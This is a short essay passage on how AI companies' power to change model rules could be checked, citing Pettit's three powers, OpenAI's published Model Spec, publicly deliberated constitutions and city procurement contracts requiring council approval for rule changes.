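Of Pettit's three powers, the public has the least protection against a company's power to change the rules for everyone at once. A user can leave one company for another as long as good alternatives exist, so neither company has much power to hold her. Published rules make it harder to single someone out, provided outsiders can check whether the company follows them.

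Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with OpenAI's published Model Spec and complain when they differ. OpenAI released an earlier version into the public domain, so anyone may copy and adapt it. The company also invited feedback, so readers can influence the text, but they can't make OpenAI change it.

The companies could give the public a larger part in writing these documents. Rost cites research in which publicly deliberated constitutions guided AI behaviour as effectively as expert-designed ones. A city buying a model to run its grid could also bargain for some control. Its contract could require the elected council's approval before the developer changes the model's rules, and let the city keep running the old version until then.
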